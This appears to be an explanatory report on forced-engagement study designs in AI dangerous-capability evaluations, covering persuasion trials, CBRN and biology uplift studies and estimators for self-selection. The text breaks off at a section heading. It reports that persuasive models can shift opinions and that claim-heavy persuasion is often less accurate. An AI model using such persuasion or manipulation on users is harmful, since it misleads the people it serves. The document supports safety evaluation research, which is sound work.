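# Forced engagement in dangerous-capability evaluations and what the results say about deployment risk

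## What forced engagement is and why evaluators use it

Forced engagement is a study design in which researchers assign, pay or require people to interact with an AI system on a set topic or task for a set time. These studies provide much of the evidence on whether AI models can change political opinions, or help an amateur make a virus or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use that evidence when they judge whether a model is safe to release. Outside a study, people decide for themselves whether to open a chatbot, what to raise with it and when to stop.

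Results with and without forced engagement can differ greatly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved by about 1 percentage point. One assigned conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved it by 21 points. The open chatbot also argued at greater length, so compulsion may not explain the whole gap. But both treatments used the same pool of volunteers, so the gap does not come from studying different people.

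In forced engagement, evaluators decide in advance that a conversation or an attempt at the task will take place. Participants consent and can leave, so "forced" is a strong word for what happens to any one of them.

### The basic terms

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter here because forced engagement is one way of setting them.

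Some evaluations need no participants. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and in red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Neither method estimates how much the AI changes a person's abilities or opinions. To estimate that, researchers run a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to a group that gets the AI treatment or a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment, after allowing for chance variation.

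Control groups are usually given some alternative to the AI model being tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, gave its control group an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that the effect of simply talking to a chatbot would not be mistaken for persuasion. The choice of control determines what the result means, because an AI model may help a great deal compared with a library but hardly at all compared with a good search engine.

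A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI access. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such work and called the term a misnomer, because some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for the same reason, and adds that organisations use "uplift" in different ways. Some mean any gain in human performance, others mean help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. Persuasion experiments are also randomized, but they don't count as uplift studies because their participants have no task to get better at.

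A trial measures an effect size, the difference between the treated group and the comparison group. Persuasion researchers often report it in percentage points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. Standard deviations (SD), which depend on how much answers vary from person to person, are also common. On their full set of questions, Velez and colleagues measured 0.034 SD for the eight weeks of covert persuasion and 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. If opinions followed a bell curve, 0.36 SD would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 64th percentile, and 0.034 SD would move them to about the 51st. When the outcome is success or failure, researchers tend to use a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

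A risk threshold is a level of capability or estimated harm at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or withholds release. Companies usually define theirs by capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets the threshold at "material uplift" enabling a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The framework calls for measuring uplift in controlled trials with and without the model, but the review criticizes it for not defining "material". A trial result from paid participants can therefore fall above or below a threshold that governs release.

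### What a study can compel

The most obvious thing for evaluators to set in advance is the topic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, assigned 76,977 British adults to experiments covering 707 political issues. Each person in the treatment group talked to a model that had been instructed to argue for a set position. Many would presumably never have raised the issue with a chatbot.

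Researchers have less control over attention. They can screen out careless writers with a writing test before the treatment, as in the 2025 experiments, and make payment depend on taking part, but they cannot make anyone care about the subject. Still, participants have set aside the time and are reading and typing replies, which campaigns cannot count on from people who see an advertisement on their phones.

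A study can also require a minimum number of turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply. Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues required at least two turns and allowed at most ten. The requirement got people to start a conversation, but most continued after they were allowed to stop. In the 2025 experiments, participants earned their fixed fee after two turns, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In 2026, the median was six turns and 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it "remains unclear" how far people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey.

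Longer studies require participants to keep attending. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial of 39 four-hour sessions. Participants were paid hourly, with a bonus for completing the protocol. The per-protocol analysis, which is restricted to people who followed the study's rules, included only those who attended at least 35 sessions or finished all the tasks early.

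Persistence after failure is harder to separate because pay and attendance rules produce it indirectly. The laboratory trial allowed unlimited attempts at each task and didn't require anyone to repeat a failed experiment, but a participant who had spoiled a batch of cells still had a reason to return to the bench the next day. Someone working alone at their own expense has to supply their own motivation to continue.

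These elements can occur separately, so describing a study only as "paid" leaves out important differences. Velez and colleagues paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so even their field experiment compelled some use of the chatbot, but participants chose what to talk about. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also paid participants but fixed the tasks. Ten people without a science background worked through set written questions over two months, while 47 with science training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks.

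### What a study can supply

Researchers also hand participants things that an ordinary user, or a real attacker, would have to find.

Gupta and colleagues gave participants a well-defined task. They assigned each one a type of weapon, a specific agent and a target, along with a persona that had a life history, a path to radicalization and a motive. The task started with acquiring the materials. A real group has to make all the earlier decisions itself, and may make them badly.

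The novices in the laboratory trial also had a fully equipped biosafety level 2 laboratory, the standard for work with moderately hazardous organisms. They had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they did not have to buy anything or build a laboratory. Hong and colleagues list both omissions as limitations of their study.

Training people to use AI matters because results depend on how well they write prompts and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, including those who would later be in the control group. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift from a complete newcomer to generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning. Participants in persuasion experiments don't need this skill, but the researchers similarly prepare the model by telling it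 to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, they used the prompting strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

Participants may also get a less restricted model. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for dangerous content and can block them. Members of the public who ask the same questions may encounter these filters.

Studies also impose restrictions that an attacker would not face. Hong and colleagues barred their participants from asking other people for help, posting on forums or studying the tasks after hours. A design with forced engagement is therefore more generous than real life in some respects and stricter in others, and a reader has to compare the conditions one by one.

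### Why evaluators accept the artificiality

The plainest reason is statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 SD needs about 120 people per group. An effect of 0.034 SD needs about 13,600. Researchers can bring both figures down by adjusting for what participants answered beforehand, as Velez and colleagues did, but the square in the formula keeps them far apart.

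Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the average effect, a study needs far more participants when few of them meet the treatment. If only one person in ten ever has the relevant conversation, and the treatment does nothing to the other nine, the average effect drops to a tenth and the study needs a hundred times as many people. Few teams could run a study that large. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, the median sample was 110 participants. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size has 80% power only for effects of a little over half a standard deviation or more. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial of that size would be too small if participants stopped engaging in the second week.

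Forced engagement also lets researchers know the dose, which is the amount of treatment a person receives in words, turns, sessions or hours. They can count the factual claims in the full transcript of each conversation, or compare a conversation with a 200-word written message on the same issue, as the 2025 persuasion experiments did. When people use a chatbot as they please, the dose depends on their interests and habits, which may themselves affect the outcome.

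Comparing models raises a similar problem, because people who choose one company's chatbot may differ from those who choose another's and may ask it different things. The 2025 experiments tested 19 models in the same format, so the models can be compared on roughly equal terms. This advantage is much greater for nine-minute conversations than for laboratory work. Paskov and colleagues point out that an uplift study needs new participants for every new model, and by the time a long trial's results are out, the models it tested may be outdated.

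Some harms are too rare and severe to study directly. Gupta and colleagues restricted their scenarios to attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties. Field data on such attacks are scarce, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that caused one, so participants wrote plans, and subject experts graded them without knowing who had used the model. Hong and colleagues had novices produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, as a model for the steps that a dangerous virus would require. A developer also has to decide before release, when there is no record of how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because a government that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed, and one that acts early may adopt measures that do not work.

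### The target and the attacker

In a persuasion experiment, the person forced to engage is the target of influence, and any harm is to that person's beliefs or choices. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a class of harms that inspecting the text alone would miss because they lie in the effect on the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies this logic beyond politics, with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India that measure changes in what participants believe and do. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers write the model's instructions, taking the place of the campaign or government that might deploy such a chatbot.

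In biology and cyber studies that model misuse, the participant who is forced to engage stands in for the attacker, and the potential victims are absent. Researchers use stand-ins because they can't realistically recruit terrorists. Paskov and colleagues note that these students and professionals differ from real adversaries in motives, incentives and constraints. One of their experts, who was working on a cybersecurity study, spoke of "proxy attackers" and worried that the laboratory tasks might not resemble real networks closely enough for the measured uplift to be meaningful.

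Pay therefore replaces different things in persuasion and biology studies. People in a persuasion study are paid to read a message that they might otherwise never have come across or chosen to keep reading. In a biology study, pay takes the place of an attacker's motive and whatever patience and resources would come with it. To interpret a persuasion result, an evaluator needs to know how many people would have such a conversation unpaid, and for how long. For a biology result, the evaluator needs to know how a paid student's effort compares with that of someone who wants to do harm.

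The relevant populations also differ. An influence campaign works on thousands or millions of people, so the average effect and the share of people reached both matter directly. A weapons attack may need only one capable group, and the average novice can be a poor guide to the most determined one. Knowing how far assigned conversations misstate the risk from political chatbots therefore does not show how far a paid laboratory trial misstates the risk from a weapons programme, or even whether it errs in the same direction.

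## What an effect measured under forced engagement estimates

The error in a risk estimate based on assigned conversations depends on whose responses the researchers averaged. In a forced trial, someone who would never have opened the chatbot outside the study counts as much as someone who talks to it every day. Standard methods for analysing trials in which some people ignore their assignment help show what forced engagement leaves out.

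### Assignment, uptake and following the rules

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person took it up. Researchers estimate it by taking the average outcome of everyone assigned to the treatment and subtracting the average outcome of everyone assigned to the control group. Besides random assignment, this requires only that dropouts not differ between the two groups in ways that affect the outcome, and that one participant's treatment not change another's answers.

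Suppose researchers offer a persuasive chatbot to half of a large sample, and nobody in the other half can get it. One in ten people offered the chatbot use it, and average support for a policy ends up 0.2 percentage points higher in their half than in the other. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer resembles the one people would get in ordinary life, the difference also estimates how far the chatbot would move average opinion in the population.

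The complier average causal effect is the effect among people who receive the treatment because of their assignment:

complier average causal effect = effect of assignment ÷ difference in uptake between the groups

In the example, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.10, or 2 points. The nine in ten people who ignored the chatbot contributed nothing to the difference between the groups, so the remaining tenth produced all of it. Velez and colleagues measured an effect of 0.034 SD for covert persuasion. Assignment raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points, so the same division gives 0.068 SD.

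The division depends on two assumptions. The first, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. This would fail if the invitation to use the chatbot led some people to read about the policy elsewhere instead. The second, monotonicity, is that nobody would do the opposite of what the assignment encourages, avoiding the chatbot if offered it but seeking it out if not.

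In uplift studies, people in the control group can often access an AI model anyway, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this unsanctioned use as a threat to validity. If 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use a model, researchers divide the difference in average outcomes between the groups by 0.6, the difference in usage. The resulting estimate excludes the 30% who would use AI whichever group they were in, and they may be the people who are best at using it.

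Per-protocol analysis drops participants who broke the study's rules. It requires the stronger assumption that the remaining participants in the two groups are comparable, at least after adjusting for characteristics the researchers measured. Randomization does not guarantee this because people decide whether to follow the rules after they learn their assignment.

Comparing only the people who stay to the end of a trial can make AI look harmful when it helps. In a hypothetical laboratory trial, each group has 100 novices, of whom 60 are able and 40 are struggling. Half of the able novices succeed, with or without AI. Without AI, all the struggling novices quit. With AI, they all stay and four of them succeed, so AI helps four people and harms nobody. By intention to treat, AI raises the success rate from 30% to 34%. Among people who stayed to the end, the success rate is 34% with AI (34 out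 of 100) and 50% without it (30 out of 60), so AI appears to lower success by 16 points.

When a study pays people to engage and nearly everyone does, the three methods give almost the same number. But a "complier" in that study is anyone who will have the conversation for money, while in a study with an unpaid offer it is someone who wants to have it. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) makes a related point about the average effect on people who receive a treatment. In a trial that imposes the treatment, this equals the average effect on everybody, but in a study that only encourages it, it is the effect on the people who volunteer.

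### Why a forced trial mixes choosers and non-choosers

Call the people who would engage of their own accord "choosers", and let p be their share of the population. Knox and colleagues show that the average effect in a randomized trial is a weighted average of the effects on people who would make different choices. With only two options, to engage or not, this becomes:

forced trial = p × (effect on choosers) + (1 − p) × (effect on non-choosers)

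In the field, non-choosers never meet the treatment, so unless it reaches them through other people their part of the sum disappears:

field = p × (effect on choosers at the dose they choose)

Suppose that 10% of people would choose to talk politics with a persuasive chatbot, and that a conversation would move them by 2 points. The other 90% would move by 12 points if they were made to talk to it. A trial that forces everyone to talk would measure an average effect of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11 points. In the field, where only the first group talks to the chatbot, the average effect across everyone would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points.

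An evaluator who knows that only 10% of people would engage might take 10% of the trial result of 11 and get 1.1, which is still five and a half times the correct figure. This discount corrects for how many people engage, but it is accurate only if they respond like the average participant, and nine-tenths of the participants would not have chosen to engage.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the three cases below, p is 10%, everyone gets the same dose, and effects are in percentage points.

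| Effect on choosers | Effect on non-choosers | Forced trial | Field | Naive discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Researchers running the forced trial would see the same 11.0 each time. The discount works only when choosers and non-choosers respond equally, and when choosers respond more strongly it gives too low a figure. In general:

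naive discount ÷ field = p + (1 − p) × (effect on non-choosers ÷ effect on choosers)

When p is small, this is close to the ratio of the two effects, so a better estimate of how many people engage removes little of the error.

Even without a discount, a forced trial can understate the effect in the field. Suppose 10% of people would choose to have the conversation, and it moves them by 12 points but irritates everyone else into moving 1 point the other way. The forced trial finds an average effect of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 points. In the field, where only the choosers have the conversation, the average effect across the whole population is 1.2 points.

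The effect may also depend on dose, or how much conversation people have. Choosers who stop after a minute may move by less than the 2 points in the first row of the table, and those who come back every evening may move by more. A trial that gives everyone one conversation of similar length cannot show how the effect varies with dose. To estimate the effect at the doses people choose, researchers would have to vary the dose at random and also find out what those doses are.

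In biology and cyber studies, the participant stands in for an attacker. Few if any paid novices would choose to attack anyone, so the trial measures the effect almost entirely on non-choosers. Since one capable group may be enough for a weapons attack, the evaluator needs the effect on choosers, without multiplying it by p. Reweighting cannot recover that effect if the sample contains no choosers.

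### Receiving and accepting a message

Persuasion researchers knew long before chatbots that experiments produce larger effects than appear in the real world. Velez and colleagues cite the psychologist Carl Hovland's 1959 paper *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* for this finding.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argues that a person must receive a political message before they can accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply these two steps to AI and argue that almost all existing research had measured only acceptance. Campaigns spend heavily to get people's attention, while a laboratory study puts the message in front of participants by design. According to Velez and colleagues,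 people who use a chatbot for other purposes receive a political message only if an opening for the subject arises and the chatbot takes it.

In the formulas above, p is the share of people who receive the message, and the effect on choosers is how far those people accept it. Measuring the two in separate studies and multiplying the results is the same as the naive discount, unless the people whose acceptance was measured resemble the people who would receive the message.

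Zaller's account gives a reason to expect that they don't. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the account as saying that moderately aware people are the easiest to persuade, because they pay enough attention to come across political messages but not enough to argue against them effectively. Paying close attention to politics makes a person more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Velez and colleagues expect the same with chatbots, since the people who raise politics with one are probably the most politically engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. If so, the direction in the first row of the table is right, though the size may not be.

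### Designs that give participants a choice

To check this, researchers have to find out who would choose to engage. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2026) traces the basic idea to the statistician Gerta Rücker, who proposed in 1989 that medical trials randomly assign a treatment to some patients and let others choose. Medical researchers have also used a simpler design, asking patients what they prefer and randomizing only those with no preference. Knox and colleagues object that this design identifies effects only for people with weak preferences or none. In a study of forced engagement, it would leave out both the people eager to take part and those who never would.

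Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, brought the choice design into political science. They randomly assigned people to a treatment group, a control group or a group that could choose between the two. In the choice group, choosers get the treatment and non-choosers do not. In the control group, neither does. The two groups therefore differ only in what happened to the choosers, and the difference between their averages is p × (effect on choosers). Dividing by p, which the researchers can read off from the choice group, gives the effect on choosers:

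effect on choosers = (choice group − control group) ÷ p

effect on non-choosers = (treatment group − choice group) ÷ (1 − p)

Gaines and Kuklinski's own study was about attack advertising. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation for a software package, reproduces their data on the 2008 presidential candidates. Democrats rated John McCain 27.1 on average in the treatment group and 30.6 in the control group, an average effect of −3.5. In the choice group, 47 of 115 Democrats (41%) chose the treatment, and the average rating across the whole group was about 26.5. The estimated effect is therefore (26.5 − 30.6) ÷ 0.41 = −10 for choosers and (27.1 − 26.5) ÷ 0.59 = +1 for non-choosers.

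Comparing the people who chose the treatment with those who declined it gives +2.3, which has the wrong sign. The two groups differed before the study began, so the comparison mixes those differences with the effect of the advertising.

The estimated effect was larger for choosers in all four comparisons, which covered two candidates and supporters of both parties. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Zaller's account. But the standard errors were very large (9.7 for the −10 above), and none of the effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

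Imprecision is a serious weakness of the design when few people choose the treatment. Srinivasan derives the standard error for the effect on choosers, assuming that half the sample gets a choice and the rest is split evenly between treatment and control:

standard error = √6 × σ ÷ (p × √N)

where N is the total sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With 10,000 participants and p at 10%, the standard error is about a quarter of a standard deviation. An ordinary trial of that size would estimate its average effect with a standard error of 0.02. Getting the standard error for choosers down to 0.05 would take 240,000 people.

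The subtraction also requires what Knox and colleagues call "no design effect", meaning that a treatment has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or were assigned it. That is a strong assumption for a conversation, because people may listen more closely to an argument they asked for and resent one they were made to sit through. The estimated effect of the treatment on choosers would then include some of the effect of choosing it.

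### More than two options

People deciding what to watch or read usually have more than two options, which makes the calculation harder. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues describe two designs that Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used to study partisan television. In one, half the participants watched an assigned programme (liberal, conservative or entertainment) and the other half chose from the same three. Arceneaux and Johnson analysed everyone who could choose as a single group, which shows what happens to average opinion when people can avoid political programmes, but not how a particular programme affects the people who would choose it.

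In Arceneaux and Johnson's other design, participants said what they would prefer to watch and then watched whatever the researchers assigned. This gives a separate effect for each stated preference. Treating it as the effect on people who actually choose a programme requires assuming that they respond, on average, like people who say they would choose it.

Knox and colleagues combined the two approaches. They asked all participants for a preference, distracted them with unrelated questions, and then randomly assigned them to either a forced trial or a free choice. The free-choice group shows how often people choose something other than their stated preference. With three or more options, the data still do not determine a single effect for each kind of chooser, because nobody observes how, for example, someone who freely chose entertainment would have responded to each news programme. Knox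 and colleagues therefore calculated bounds, the range of effects compatible with the data.

The design was tested on 3,023 American adults in June 2014, using television clips. Of those who said they would watch entertainment, 91% did so when given the choice, compared with only 78% of those who said they would watch news from the opposing political side. When stated preferences were taken at face value, opposing news appeared to lower this second group's opinion of the media relative to entertainment, but the bounds on the effect were centred on zero.

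In a larger, direct test of persuasion, De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues had 7,298 people read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, which was either assigned to them or chosen by them. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except that one opposed marijuana legalization and the other supported it. In the half who were assigned an article, reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one made opinions about 4 points more conservative among people who preferred entertainment. The shift was 3.5 points among those who preferred Fox and a statistically insignificant 1.8 among those who preferred MSNBC.

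People who would have avoided partisan news were thus about as persuadable as Fox's readers and perhaps twice as persuadable as MSNBC's. If the ratio for chatbots were similar, the naive discount would be too high by a factor of roughly 1 to 2, well below the 5.5 in the invented example. The comparison is loose because this experiment set two partisan articles against each other. The estimates are also fragile. For the entertainment group, the bounds include zero once the analysis allows a difference of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the average opinions of people who state a preference and people who act on it. After accounting for sampling error, a difference of 0.01 is enough.

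Another weakness is that p depends on what else is on offer. In the free-choice half, about 70% of people picked one of the two partisan articles. In a pretest with several entertainment options, such a large majority chose entertainment that running the full study that way would have been unaffordable. A chatbot that discusses tax policy competes with everything else on a person's phone, so a share measured with a short menu could be far too high. *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* similarly concludes that randomization hides differences between people who would select different messages, but that those selections are complex enough to be hard to study realistically.

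### Asking for a price

Srinivasan shows that the alternative offered to participants can reverse a study's conclusion. For example, a political video might persuade only people who are moderately willing to watch it. If the alternative is attractive, they choose it and the video seems to work best on people who avoid it, whereas with a dull alternative they would choose the video, and it would seem to work best on its own audience.

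His solution is to measure willingness before the experiment, without reference to any alternative. Each participant states the lowest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement, and a computer then draws a wage. Anyone whose minimum is below that wage enters the trial and receives the drawn amount. Participants do best by stating their true minimum, because overstating it can only make them miss a wage they would have accepted, and understating it can commit them to one they would have refused.

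In September 2025 Srinivasan used this method to test advertisements about gun control on American adults. An advertisement in favour of gun control did not detectably change how highly participants overall ranked gun laws among five issues. Among roughly the third who were most willing to watch, it raised the ranking by 0.33 places (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.66). Among the least willing third, the estimated effect was zero.

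This is a measured but weak example of choosers responding more strongly, where discounting the overall average would understate the effect on the real audience. The standard errors imply that the gap between the most and least willing groups has a standard error of about 0.25, so chance could easily have produced it. An advertisement against gun control lowered support for gun control by similar amounts at every level of willingness, so the naive discount would have been about right in that case. These results and the marijuana experiment show no general rule about which group responds more, so an evaluator would have to measure it for the treatment in question.

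Stated prices have limits too. Of 883 recruits, 60 did not enter the trial, nearly all after declining a wage of $1, so the people most averse to political advertising are missing from the results. The stated prices were only modestly related to how often participants said they skip advertisements. Srinivasan acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that choices in any of these studies predict what people do outside them.

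Evaluators could also give novices in a biology trial a choice about using an AI model, or put a price on using it, to learn who would keep using it in the lab without being paid to. This would measure tolerance for laboratory work, which is a different trait from willingness to build a weapon.

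## Persuasion experiments with assigned conversations

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from trials in which no group could choose whether to talk to an AI. These trials cannot show how the effects differ between people who would choose the conversation and people who would not. They can show what happens once a conversation takes place, which models persuade best and, with less certainty, why.

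### A standard trial

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual pattern. The researchers recruited people in Britain through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. Those who passed a writing test read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, and answered some questions about themselves.

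A computer then assigned each participant a political issue. The participant read three statements expressing the same opinion on it, rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. In the treatment group, most participants then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of that opinion. The model, which of eight persuasion strategies it used, and whether it received personal information about the participant were randomly assigned. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again, answered questions about the conversation and read a debriefing.

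In the first experiment, participants who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o gave final ratings about 9 points higher than the control group, after adjusting for initial ratings. At most 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, so the average includes nearly everyone who started. The sample excludes people who don't take paid surveys.

Other teams have kept this basic design and changed the persuader, the outcome or the comparison. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots promoted candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders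 in their 2026 experiments. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

| Study | What the treatment group had to do | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Discuss an assigned issue for at least two turns | No persuasive conversation, or a 200-word message | One month later |
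| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Talk to a chatbot promoting an assigned candidate | A chatbot promoting the rival | Over a month later (US) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Discuss one of two assigned policies | An unrelated video or blank page, or an advertisement | Straight afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Discuss an assigned policy or a charity for at least two turns | A neutral chat, or a human persuader | 4.5 to 10 months later |
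| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026 | Discuss a policy, an investment or a food supplement for at least five turns | One-sided information cards | Straight afterwards |

Participants in the Google DeepMind studies had the least choice. Besides requiring five turns, the researchers barred them from leaving the browser window so that they could not discover that the organisations mentioned in the study were invented. However, people in the health studies could choose sleep, digestion or inflammation as their topic.

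### What the comparisons show

The size of the measured effect depends on the comparison. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot promoting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to one promoting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. This gap includes both the first group's shift towards Carney and the second group's shift away from him. Among those who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5.0 points over the conversation.

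The gaps between the two chatbots were smaller in the United States, at 3.1 points for Kamala Harris and 2.2 for Donald Trump, than in Poland, at 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Lin and colleagues asked what people would do if the election were held that day, so these are changes in stated intentions.

Comparing AI with advertising gives a better idea of what AI might add to a campaign. In the immigration part of their first experiment, Chen and colleagues asked whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. An advertisement raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI models raised it by 20.3. For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between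 the samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for AI. These figures count people who moved into or out of agreement, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0-to-100 scale.

Participants had to watch the advertisement just as they had to hold the conversation, so the comparison shows that AI persuades better per person reached, but not how many people chatbots or advertisements would reach. The chatbots also used more words, typically 614 per conversation, while an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds has room for perhaps 75 to 150 spoken words.

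The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary survey participants, 6.9 for professional canvassers and about 13 for the AI models.

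Forty-three of the debaters returned and had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect after coaching was 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

These results come from typed conversations between strangers. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, and the humans could not start their next message until their partner had answered. Canvassers normally work face to face, so the experiments do not show that AI would be more persuasive than they are in person.

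In the Google DeepMind studies, the control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the results show how much more effect a conversation had than biased reading material. The difference was largest in finance, smaller in public policy and smallest in health. When the researchers gave the model a persuasive goal on health but did not tell it to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. The researchers suggest that safety restrictions on health topics may have made the model dull, and participants did rate it as more repetitive on those topics. Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An effect measured on one topic in one country is therefore weak evidence about other topics or countries, even if participants are equally forced to engage.

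### Information density

Persuasive AI models tend to make many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. In their 2025 study, models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out participants' views before arguing, moved opinion less than those simply told to be persuasive.

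Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers assigned strategies at random, so interested participants prompting the model to say more cannot alone explain the pattern. But a strategy also changes other things, such as tone.

In one condition of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly by holding the AI to about 55 words per reply and making participants wait 92 seconds for each one. Normally the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment.

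Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. In 2025, models that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction but found no overall advantage. In their second experiment, the instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques, and found almost no association between citing sources or numbers and changes in attitude. This analysis was exploratory, and the conversations may have differed in other ways.

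Lin and colleagues tried the reverse, telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this shrank the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 points. It did not significantly change the vote for Carney, or first-round voting intentions in Poland. Chen and colleagues point out that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, so even the Poilievre result might exaggerate the role of information.

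The slowed-down AI is the best evidence that information is the mechanism, but the restriction changed length, speed and claims together. Supplying a lot of information seems to be one reliable way for many models to persuade. It is not the only way, since GPT-5 did better without the instruction.

### Why attention matters

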